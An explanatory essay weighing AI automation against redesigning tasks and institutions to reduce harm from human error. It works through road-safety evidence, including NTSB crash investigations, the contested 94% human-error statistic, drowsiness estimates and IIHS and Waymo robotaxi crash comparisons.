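# When redesigning an institution does more good than building a more capable AI system

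## What does it mean to automate a human failure, and what does it mean to redesign instead?

A human failure is a lapse, such as falling asleep, looking away or misjudging a distance, that contributes to harm on the road, in a hospital or in an office. There are two broad ways to reduce that harm. Automation gives some or all of the job to a machine, increasingly an AI system. Redesign leaves the job with people but changes the task, the rules, the workplace or the surroundings so that lapses become rarer or do less damage. The two compete for money and attention, although they often work well together. Road transport is a good place to compare them because researchers have measured both.

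### One crash and four responses

At about 2:40 pm on 28 June 2025, a lorry heading west on Interstate 20 near Terrell, Texas, came up behind a queue caused by an earlier crash. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the speed limit was 75 mph. Without slowing down, the lorry hit a Ford pickup at the back of the queue and pushed it into a Jeep, killing four people in the pickup and the driver of the Jeep. This is the preliminary account in *Multivehicle End-of-Queue Crash on Interstate 20* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The lorry driver told investigators that he had fallen asleep, according to CBS News' *Fatal Texas crash exposes oversight failures as troubled trucking firms keep hauling*. He was carrying US mail from Atlanta, more than 700 miles away. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty and was sentenced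 to 20 years in prison, according to KTBB's *Truck driver sentenced in fatal pileup*.

The sentence closed the criminal case. Four quite different measures might lower the odds of the next such crash.

The most ambitious is a lorry that drives itself, so there is no driver to fall asleep. Aurora, a US company, already runs them on Texas freight routes. Quartz (2026) describes an arrangement in which Aurora's system drives the long stretch between distribution centres for the distributor McLane, and McLane's own drivers make the local deliveries. An observer sits in the cab at the request of the truck maker, Paccar, but does none of the driving. This is full automation, meaning that a machine does the whole task and no person is responsible for performing it or watching it continuously. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* shows the commercial attraction, since the route from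 Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, further than one driver may legally go in a day's duty. For now, though, Aurora keeps an observer aboard and follows the hours rules, so the limit on a person's hours still restricts its trips.

Engineers grade driving automation systems on a six-level scale, according to how much of the driving a system does on a sustained basis. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), published by SAE International, a standards body.

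| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in a defined area or set of conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing, within those limits |
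| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are partial automation, in which the machine works continuously but a person must supervise and be ready to take over. Aurora's lorries and driverless cars are at Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, within a defined area or set of conditions. Level 3 is in between. A tired driver doesn't have to watch the road, but must stay awake in case the system signals them to take over.

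A much more limited system might have been enough at Terrell. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the driver, but it monitors the gap ahead and brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. The 2016 edition of SAE International's standard excludes it from driving automation because it acts only for a moment, and the 2021 edition also excludes systems that only warn. Automatic emergency braking is a narrow tool, meaning a system that is built for one bounded function and does not choose its own goals.

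The NTSB has pressed for collision warning and automatic braking after other crashes of this type, among them a 2023 collision in Ohio that killed six people, the subject of Overdrive's *'Inattentive' truck driver blamed for fatal 2023 truck-bus crash* (2025). Another happened at Kenly, North Carolina, in July 2024, when a lorry ran into a slow queue at an estimated 70 mph and five people died. According to NTSB's *Multivehicle Work Zone Collision and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 95* (2026), a package of driver aids was available for that lorry when it was new, and the lorry did not have it. The carrier had acquired the vehicle in a merger and said that the previous owner had never asked for the technology. (The NTSB could not establish whether the Kenly driver was tired. It found inattention "for unknown reasons".)

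A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many kinds of task and chooses its own steps. In this example, a general agent would run the haulage firm, accepting loads, planning routes, booking rest stops and haggling with freight brokers. Neither the driverless lorry nor the brake is a general agent. How much of a job a machine takes over is separate from how wide its remit is. Fully automating driving requires only a machine that drives, which is one reason some researchers would rather developers built narrow tools.

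A different response is to leave the cab unchanged and reduce the driver's fatigue. In 2009, a lorry hit a queue of stopped cars in Oklahoma and killed ten people. The NTSB linked the driver's fatigue to his work schedule, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. His shift began at 3 a.m., he had probably slept for less than five hours beforehand, and he had been on the road for more than ten hours when he hit the cars without braking. Giving him a later start would be task redesign, which means changing the steps, pace or physical surroundings of a task so that lapses are rarer or less harmful. Changing how the firm pays him, or holding the customer responsible for deadlines that no rested driver could meet, would be institutional redesign, which means changing the rules, incentives, staffing, funding or duties under which people do the task.

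The alternative is to assume that some driver will always be asleep and change what lies in front of him. Sending the mail by rail would take the lorry off the interstate for most of the journey. Protecting the queue would mean warning approaching traffic, slowing it earlier, or parking something behind the last car to absorb a hit. Road engineers who follow the Safe System approach assume that people will make mistakes, and they design roads, speeds and vehicles so that those mistakes do not kill anyone.

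The work zone at Kenly could have been redesigned in several ways. The only sign the driver had passed stood about 1,340 feet before the point of impact, or about 13 seconds away at 70 mph. It read "Left Lane Closed" and "Merge Right" but didn't mention slow traffic. Nobody had lowered the speed limit for the roadworks. North Carolina's newer specifications would have required another message board about four miles earlier, but the state had not updated its existing contracts. California's highway department drew similar criticism after a coach hit a stationary lorry in 2016, killing 13 people. The NTSB faulted the department's traffic management plan as well as fatigue, according to ISHN's *Fatigue, stopped traffic caused multi-fatality wreck*.

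Better roadworks signs can address only a small share of these crashes, however. The NTSB counted 3,385 heavy lorries that ran into the back of another vehicle in fatal US crashes between 2010 and 2022, and only 446 (about 13%) were in work zones. The queue at Terrell formed because of a crash, so nobody could have put out signs in advance. Protecting it would have required equipment that detects stopped traffic and warns drivers within minutes.

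The four can be combined. After Kenly, the NTSB repeated its calls for collision warning, driver-monitoring devices and extra traffic control at roadworks. Aurora's deal with McLane automates one part of the job and reorganizes the rest around local deliveries. Sometimes a machine helps little until the jobs around it change. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* describes how this happened with an internal chatbot at the consultancy McKinsey. Typical users reported spending roughly 30% less time on research, but junior consultants were passing on facts that the chatbot had invented, and checking them took up the time saved. The firm then put named people in charge of prompts, style guides and escalation, and throughput improved, though the business school gives no figure for the improvement.

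### The final error and the conditions behind it

The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. On the person approach, the cause is somebody's forgetfulness, carelessness or weakness, and the remedies are posters, retraining, discipline and blame. On the system approach, people will always err, so investigators should study why the defences failed. Reason pictures those defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

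Reason says the holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the danger: slips, lapses and broken rules. Latent conditions are weaknesses in the organisation or design that exist before the final error and make it likely or harmful. They come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. Some create the circumstances in which people err, such as time pressure, understaffing and fatigue. Others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming, so it is better to drain the swamp of latent conditions in which they breed.

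At Terrell the active failure was the driver falling asleep. CBS News found many possible latent conditions behind it. The carrier, Hope Trans, had failed 35.4% of its vehicle inspections over two years, against a national average of 23.1%. Inspectors had repeatedly cited its drivers for falsifying their hours or failing to log them. The people behind it had run at least three earlier haulage firms that closed after safety problems, and more than a dozen lorries had passed from one firm to the next. A government audit had found that the Postal Service did not track its contractors' crashes, though 43 contractors had been in at least 373 crashes between 2018 and 2022, with 89 deaths. Most of this was on record before June 2025, which fits Reason's claim that organisations can find and fix latent conditions before anyone gets hurt. However, a reporter can find earlier problems after any disaster,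 and while these facts are good evidence that the carrier was badly supervised, they don't show how long the driver had been awake.

Completed investigations often identify both the human failure and the conditions around it. For a fatal coach crash at Highland, Illinois, NTSB (2025) cited the driver's fatigue, poor oversight by the company and a shortage of safe lorry parking. In a fatal crash at an Ohio toll plaza, the road layout seems to have been the main cause. The NTSB found that last-minute lane changes and large differences in speed had created a hazard that the lorry driver could not avoid in time, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Fatal Crash Exposes Toll Plaza Risks* (2026). A driverless lorry might react faster, but it would face the same layout.

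Reason also points out that in the organisations with the best safety records, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers, people keep things safe by adjusting to events that procedures don't cover. Removing people therefore removes these adjustments as well as their lapses.

### Where AI falls in the hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank remedies on a ladder. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for occupational safety research, has five rungs, with the most effective at the top:

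1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution replaces its source with something safer.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people, for example with barriers.
4. Administrative controls change working practice through training, job rotation, rest breaks and the like.
5. Protective equipment is what the worker wears.

The top three rank higher because they work without much human effort. The bottom two need continuous effort from workers and supervisors, and an exhausted person lacks the energy for it. Kenly gives an example from near the bottom. The nearest thing to protective equipment in a stationary car is a seat belt, and the NTSB thought a seat belt was unlikely to have saved the passenger who was not wearing one.

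AI's place in NIOSH's hierarchy of controls depends on how one describes the hazard. A driverless lorry eliminates the hazard if the hazard is a tired driver. But if the hazard is a heavy vehicle closing on stopped cars at 70 mph, the lorry only substitutes one means of control for another, and NIOSH's condition for substitution is that the new risks be compared with the old ones. An automatic emergency brake is an engineering control, and a good one by NIOSH's criteria, since it needs almost nothing from the user. A device that beeps at a drowsy driver ranks lower because the driver still has to respond.

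Hospitals have their own rankings of safety measures, which differ on where to place software. NCPS, the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, lists physical interlocks and simpler processes as "stronger" actions but software changes as "intermediate", alongside extra staff and lighter workloads. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, 2025) groups automation with interlocks and simplification, above training and rules. The difference is understandable because "software" covers both controls that prevent a pump from delivering a fatal dose and pop-ups that a nurse dismisses forty times a shift.

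The ladder is also awkward for reformers, because it ranks much institutional redesign below a decent brake. Rest breaks, for example, are an administrative control, on the second-lowest rung. But these rankings are rules of thumb about types of remedy, and they don't show how many deaths a particular brake or rota would prevent.

### The technological fix and its critics

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, made the classic case for working around human behaviour instead of reforming it. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, so solving it socially means persuading each of them, while a technical solution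 needs far fewer people to agree. He thought the intrauterine device was probably the most important of the newer fixes, because it requires motivation only once, while the contraceptive pill requires it every day. He also repeated the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that building safer cars would cut deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

Weinberg conceded that technological fixes are incomplete, tend to replace one social problem with another, and still require social action to put into effect. They do reliably "buy time". He was too confident that engineers can tell in advance what will work. He expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but this did not happen.

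Critics later called this outlook "solutionism", a term associated with the writer Evgeny Morozov. Shelley (2018), in *Self-driving cars and technology solutionism?*, applies the term to roads. Companies sell products to individuals where governments could act for everyone. Narrower lanes or kerbs that jut out at crossings might make streets safer sooner, for less money, and for people who will never be able to afford a self-driving car. Shelley poses this as a question and gives no cost figures. He also explains that the product tends to win out because commuters vote against anything that slows them down but may happily buy a car that spares them the driving.

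Weinberg and Reason agree more than the quarrel suggests. Both gave up on urging people to behave better, and a safer car counts as a fix for Weinberg and a system defence for Reason. They still disagree about which part of the system to change.

The best argument for automation is that it need not wait for anyone else to reform. A haulier can buy a lorry that brakes or drives itself, and that protection works in every queue on every road, including queues nobody planned for. Institutions can be very slow even when a reform takes only a few decisions. CBS News found that a bill that would merely make the Postal Service track and report fatal crashes involving its mail lorries passed the House of Representatives by a wide margin in March 2025, then sat in a Senate committee without a hearing.

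Redesign can also help against a wider range of failures. A lorry can run into a line of stopped cars because its driver is asleep or drunk, a tyre bursts or its software fails, and a well-protected queue helps in each case. A schedule that gives a driver enough rest makes him safer on the road and also when he is loading, reversing or driving home. If a machine takes over one task but the underlying conditions stay the same, they will keep causing failures in all the others.

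A developer with a year of engineers' time, or a funder with a fixed sum, has to decide whether that effort or money would prevent more harm if it went into a more capable AI system, a narrow tool, or changes to the task and the institution around it. They can decide this without settling the question in general. Their choice depends on the marginal effect, which is the difference that one more unit of money or effort makes, given what would have happened anyway. Aurora will probably go on building driverless lorries whether or not a charity helps, while a stalled bill may need somebody to push for it. In another field, the reverse could easily be true.

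## How much harm would disappear if people were never tired or distracted?

Eliminating tiredness and distraction can't prevent more harm than they cause, so their share of the harm matters to anyone choosing between a more capable AI system and a redesign. The best-known figure for road crashes is much broader, covering all human error, which is said to cause 94% of them. For years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, included this claim on its website in a passage on the promise of automated vehicles. The figure comes from a real survey, but it doesn't measure what causes crashes.

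### Where the 94% came from

The source is a two-page memo, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). It summarises a survey that Congress authorised ten years earlier, largely to help engineers develop crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes the method in full. From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach crashes before anyone had cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, examined the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 items of data. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had set out for it, the police were still there, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The final sample had about 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted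 to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

People later quoted the result as 94% of "serious" crashes, but nearly half the drivers in the survey were unhurt and fewer than 1% died. The survey also left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when many drivers fall asleep at the wheel.

For each crash, the researchers identified the event that made it imminent, such as a car drifting over a lane line. They then chose a "critical reason", normally one per crash, meaning the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the causal chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine one in the remaining 2%.

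Of the crashes attributed to drivers, 41% were due to recognition errors, such as not looking properly or being distracted. Decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, made up 33%, and performance errors, such as oversteering, 11%. Another 7% were "non-performance" errors, chiefly sleep and sudden illness, and the last 8% were a mixture. In the 2008 report's finer breakdown, drivers who were asleep account for only 3.2%. Adding distraction inside the car (10.7%), distraction outside it (3.8%) and daydreaming (3.2%) brings the total to about 21%. So even in the survey behind the 94% figure, sleep and distraction were the final failure in only about a fifth of these crashes.

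NHTSA warned in the memo that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". In 2008 it had also acknowledged that picking a single reason can be subjective, and two cases from its crash survey illustrate this. In one, a pickup with 1/32 of an inch of tread left on its rear tyres lost control in heavy rain while its driver was trying to overtake a minivan. The researchers coded the critical reason as a driver going too fast for the conditions. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Alexandra Mueller, 2022) describes the other case, in which a Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tyres slid off a wet bend after driving through standing water. The researchers listed excessive speed as an associated factor but coded the critical reason as the tyres. Both crashes combined worn tyres, rain and too much speed, but the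 first counts towards the 94% for drivers and the second towards the 2% for vehicles.

Fatigue can also go uncounted in the headline categories. A 22-year-old who had spent 14 of the previous 24 hours in airports and on planes rolled an SUV on a wet curve. The researchers noted that she was fatigued, but they again recorded the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions.

In Reason's terms, a critical reason is nearly always an active failure. The researchers recorded background conditions separately, without judging whether they had contributed to the crash. The road or weather was the critical reason in 2% of crashes, but 16.3% of the vehicles faced at least one adverse road condition, usually a wet or slippery surface.

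Figures this high long predate the survey. Bryant Walker Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* lists studies that attributed 90–93% (US, 1979), 95% (Britain, 1980) and 99% (US, 2001) of crashes to human error. Smith thought that "some ninety percent" was a good place to start a discussion of automation but a bad place to end it. Several NHTSA officials told him that they deliberately avoided the language of causation. But according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the federal transport department recast the memo as a finding that 94% of serious crashes were "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles.

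In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, publicly called the use of the figure dangerous because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the transport department, which was then committing to the Safe System approach. NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Homendy told Streetsblog that driverless-car companies had seized on the number as proof that their cars would fix the problem. When asked for the true percentage, she did not give one, which seems right because a crash with several causes has no single correct share to assign to the driver.

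### What perfect attention would prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, reanalyzed the same case files. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) examined all the driver-related factors in more than 5,000 crashes, whereas the 94% figure is based only on the final factor in each crash. It sorted the factors into five categories, which IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains with examples.

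| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, poor visibility, spotting a hazard too late | 23% had only this kind of factor |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, aggressive driving, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
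| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or what another road user will do | 17% |

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with sensors that always worked. Such vehicles would never be drunk, asleep or distracted, so they would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation. That makes 33%. The other 67% could still happen if the machines otherwise drove like people. (The last three shares in the table add up to 81% rather than 67% because many of those crashes had more than one kind of factor.)

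Whether the remaining crashes happen depends mostly on how cautiously developers program the car to drive. Speeding featured in 23% of all the crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. Drivers often choose to do these things, and a passenger who is late for work may want the car to do them too. IIHS concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of the passenger's preferences when the two conflict. The car would have to obey traffic laws and also drive more slowly than a person would in fog or among crowds of pedestrians. Driving this safely takes more than good sensors. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, eventually identified Elaine Herzberg at the side of the road, but it did not predict that she would cross, and it hit and killed her.

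The 33% is best read as the result of a thought experiment, not as a forecast. It assumes better sensors and worse judgement than self-driving cars would probably have. For example, it assumes that they would speed as often as people do, although a speed limit is one of the easier rules to program. Driverless cars now have a crash record, which is better evidence of what they prevent.

The estimate includes crashes involving drunk drivers and heart attacks, so it doesn't isolate tiredness and distraction. The share attributed to incapacitation is probably too low because the survey is missing night hours. The estimate also leaves out crashes in which a driver was both distracted and speeding, some of which an attentive driver would have avoided.

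### How many deaths involve a tired or distracted driver

Estimates vary by a factor of ten or more for drowsiness, and the method explains most of the gap.

Police reports give the lowest numbers. Of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, 644 (1.6%) died in crashes where police recorded a drowsy driver, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The count for distraction was 3,208 (8.2%). Both are almost certainly far too low. An officer can test for alcohol at the roadside but not for sleepiness, and a crash tends to wake a sleepy driver (Macek, *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, 2026). Some police forms have no box for distraction, so it is counted only if the officer mentions it in the written account (NHTSA, *Distracted Driving in 2024*, 2026).

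Cameras inside cars avoid this problem. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 3,500 American volunteers drove vehicles fitted with them. Researchers watched the drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes and judged that about 9% involved drowsiness, Macek reports. Most of those crashes were minor, so the figure may not hold for deaths. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) also drew on observation of ordinary driving. It estimates that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019. A later NHTSA model estimated 12,405 such deaths in 2021, or 28% of all traffic deaths, according to GHSA's *A Road Map for Safer Roads* (2025). In-depth investigations in Norway found a similar share, with inattention by at-fault drivers contributing to almost a third of fatal crashes, NHTSA notes.

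*Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) probably provides the best current estimate of the share of fatal crashes that involve a drowsy driver. It puts the share at 17.6%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 11.9% to 23.4%. The Foundation began with crashes that specialist teams had investigated in depth. In 41% of these cases, and in 83% of those where the driver died, the teams could not establish whether the driver had been alert. The Foundation therefore built a statistical model to estimate drowsiness from known details such as the time of day, the driver's age, the type of road and how the vehicles collided. It tested the model by hiding known answers and checking that the model recovered the right percentage, then applied it to every fatal crash involving a car or other light vehicle.

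The true share could be higher, because the investigators counted only drivers who were asleep or dozing, and the model did not cover lorry drivers. But the specialist sample contained few fatal crashes, so the estimate depends on drowsiness having much the same signs in fatal crashes as in other crashes.

### From involvement to cause

A drowsy driver can be in a crash that would have happened anyway. Macek applies the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's proportion to 2023 and describes the resulting 6,326 deaths as "caused by drowsy driving", but the Foundation said it could not determine whether drowsiness had caused any given crash. However, it found that only 0.4% of drivers whose vehicle had been struck by another were drowsy, compared with 14% of the other drivers. These figures should be similar if drowsiness made no difference, so it clearly does a good deal of harm.

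Epidemiologists estimate how much with the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if nobody were exposed to the risk:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

Here p is the share of driving that people do while drowsy, and RR is the relative risk, or how many times as likely a crash is in drowsy driving as in alert driving. If the crash rate of alert driving is 1, the overall rate is (1 − p) + p × RR, which equals 1 + p(RR − 1). If everyone were alert, the overall rate would fall to 1, a drop of p(RR − 1). Dividing that drop by the overall rate gives the fraction of crashes that would disappear.

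The camera study gives both inputs. Drivers were drowsy during about 1.57% of ordinary driving and in about 9% of crashes. Of every 100 crashes, then, 91 involved alert drivers, who did 98.43% of the driving. At the same rate, the drowsy 1.57% of driving would have produced about 1.5 crashes. It produced 9, so RR is about 6.2. The fraction is 0.0157 × 5.2, or 0.082, divided by 1.082, which is about 7.5%. Making everyone alert would therefore have prevented only about 7.5 of the 9 crashes in every 100 that involved drowsiness.

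This estimate attributes all of the extra risk to drowsiness, which is too simple. Tired people drive more at night, and about a third of the drowsy drivers in the fatal crashes the Foundation studied had also been drinking. If drowsiness alone multiplied the risk by 4, and darkness and alcohol explained the rest, the fraction would fall to 4.5%. Blincoe and colleagues made a comparable correction for alcohol, judging that it caused roughly 82% of the crashes in which it was involved.

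For fatal crashes, putting the Foundation's 17.6% into the same calculation gives an attributable fraction of about 16%. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined drowsiness differently. The 29% for distraction is harder to interpret. NHTSA describes it in one research note as the share of crashes in which distraction was "involved", and in another, *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024*, as the share that distraction causes. If distraction caused the full 29% and no crash involved both problems, these central estimates imply that perfectly rested and attentive drivers would prevent at most about 45% of US road deaths. The real figure is probably well below that, which would still be an enormous gain but far less than 94%.

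### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Suppose a crash like the one at Terrell needed three things: a drowsy driver, a high speed and an unprotected queue. An alert driver would have prevented 100% of the harm, and so would a lower speed or a protected queue. The three shares add up to 300% because each measures the harm that changing one factor alone would have prevented, so the same harm is counted three times.

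Across many crashes the overlap is only partial. Here is an invented set of 100:

| Number of crashes | What each one needed |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | A drowsy driver, driving too fast and an unprotected queue |
| 30 | A drowsy driver only |
| 20 | Driving too fast and an unprotected queue |
| 10 | None of these |

Keeping drivers alert would prevent 70 of these 100 crashes, slowing them down would prevent 60, and protecting the queues would prevent 60. These add up to 190% because some crashes could be prevented in more than one way. Protecting the queues would work without any change to the drivers, so the fact that human error played a part in 90 of the crashes doesn't show that drivers must be replaced. A machine that never tired would prevent ten more crashes than protecting the queues, and whether those ten justify choosing it depends on what each measure costs and how soon it could be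 in place.

Each measure also prevents fewer crashes when the other is already in place. Protecting the queues leaves only 40 crashes, so keeping drivers alert then prevents 30 crashes instead of 70. If every driver is already alert, protecting the queues prevents only 20. A funder who adds up the headline benefits of two measures will therefore often count the same lives twice.

The factors in real crashes overlap in this way. Among drivers of cars and other light vehicles in fatal US crashes in 2024, NHTSA counted 9,078 who were over the alcohol limit, 7,439 who were speeding and 9,771 who were not wearing a seat belt. Those counts add up to 26,288 but cover only 18,064 drivers, because many did two of these things and 1,565 did all three. Shares of deaths overlap too. Drink-driving crashes account for 30% of deaths, speeding for 29%, distraction for about 29% and drowsiness for 18%, which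 adds up to more than 100% even without counting badly designed roads.

Some fatal head-on collisions could be prevented either by keeping the driver awake or by putting a barrier between opposing lanes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that 45% of the drivers who crossed the centre line and hit someone head-on in a fatal crash were drowsy. Macek cites a Florida study in which steel cable barriers between carriageways stopped 97.4% of the vehicles that hit them from crossing over. However, many head-on crashes happen on roads with no room for such a barrier.

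## What happens when AI takes over the whole task?

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their safety with that of human drivers. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs robotaxis (driverless taxis) in several US cities. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same places. It is less certain that they would do so on other roads or in much larger fleets, or that they also reduce deaths. Part of the safety gain may come from the rules Waymo follows rather than from how well its software drives.

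### The 2026 IIHS study

Driverless-car companies report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. NHTSA has required the companies to file crash reports since 2021, and until June 2025 almost any physical contact counted. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report more than half of all crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

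Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this problem for IIHS by reading the reports one by one. They removed duplicates from 1,692 records dated July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, including 64 with no human driver.

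Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo alone. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

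The weak point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes were serious enough to report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. For Waymo to match the human rate, the researchers would have had to misjudge 139, or 45%, of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they set aside as too minor. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in crashes from all companies, and found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had rejected.

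| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it means very little. The human crash rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile, so the true gap in San Francisco is probably wider than 35%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain it.

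The gain varied a lot by type of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, sideswipes 77%, and side-on and angled collisions 61%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's cars were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no improvement. A driverless lorry would probably not have hit the queue at Terrell, but a driverless car at the back of that queue could not have stopped a sleeping driver from hitting it.

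### Waymo's own figures

On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) released a much larger set of results, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Waymo compares its record with police data for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
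| Airbag fires in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag fires in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The larger sample also provides better evidence about people outside the car. IIHS had only three cyclist crashes, too few to support a conclusion. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected from human drivers, and seven that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected. The biggest reduction in absolute terms was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below the number expected and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, the other vehicle hit the self-driving car in 13 of the 15 front-to-rear crashes between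 two vehicles.

Waymo publishes its data so that others can check these results, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. But the company chooses the human benchmark, which affects the results. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and raises the police count to allow for unreported injuries. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they account for much of the difference between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes and the more modest IIHS results for the city.

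Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% lower than the uncorrected IIHS average for human drivers, which is 1.49. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, which has to report every alleged injury, so the true reduction on city streets is probably well above 55%.

### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected the main objections from transport researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered him point by point. (Its writer discloses being married to a Google employee.)

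IIHS and Waymo both compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and left out freeways, which answers much of the objection that the cars have had easier roads. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that they had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. That would be a serious problem if the comparison were with the national average, though The Argument notes that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous per mile than the average American road. Waymo's cars may still have had somewhat easier roads, because about a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. IIHS couldn't correct for this because it had no mileage figures broken down by speed limit. Snow is also missing from both sides of the comparison.

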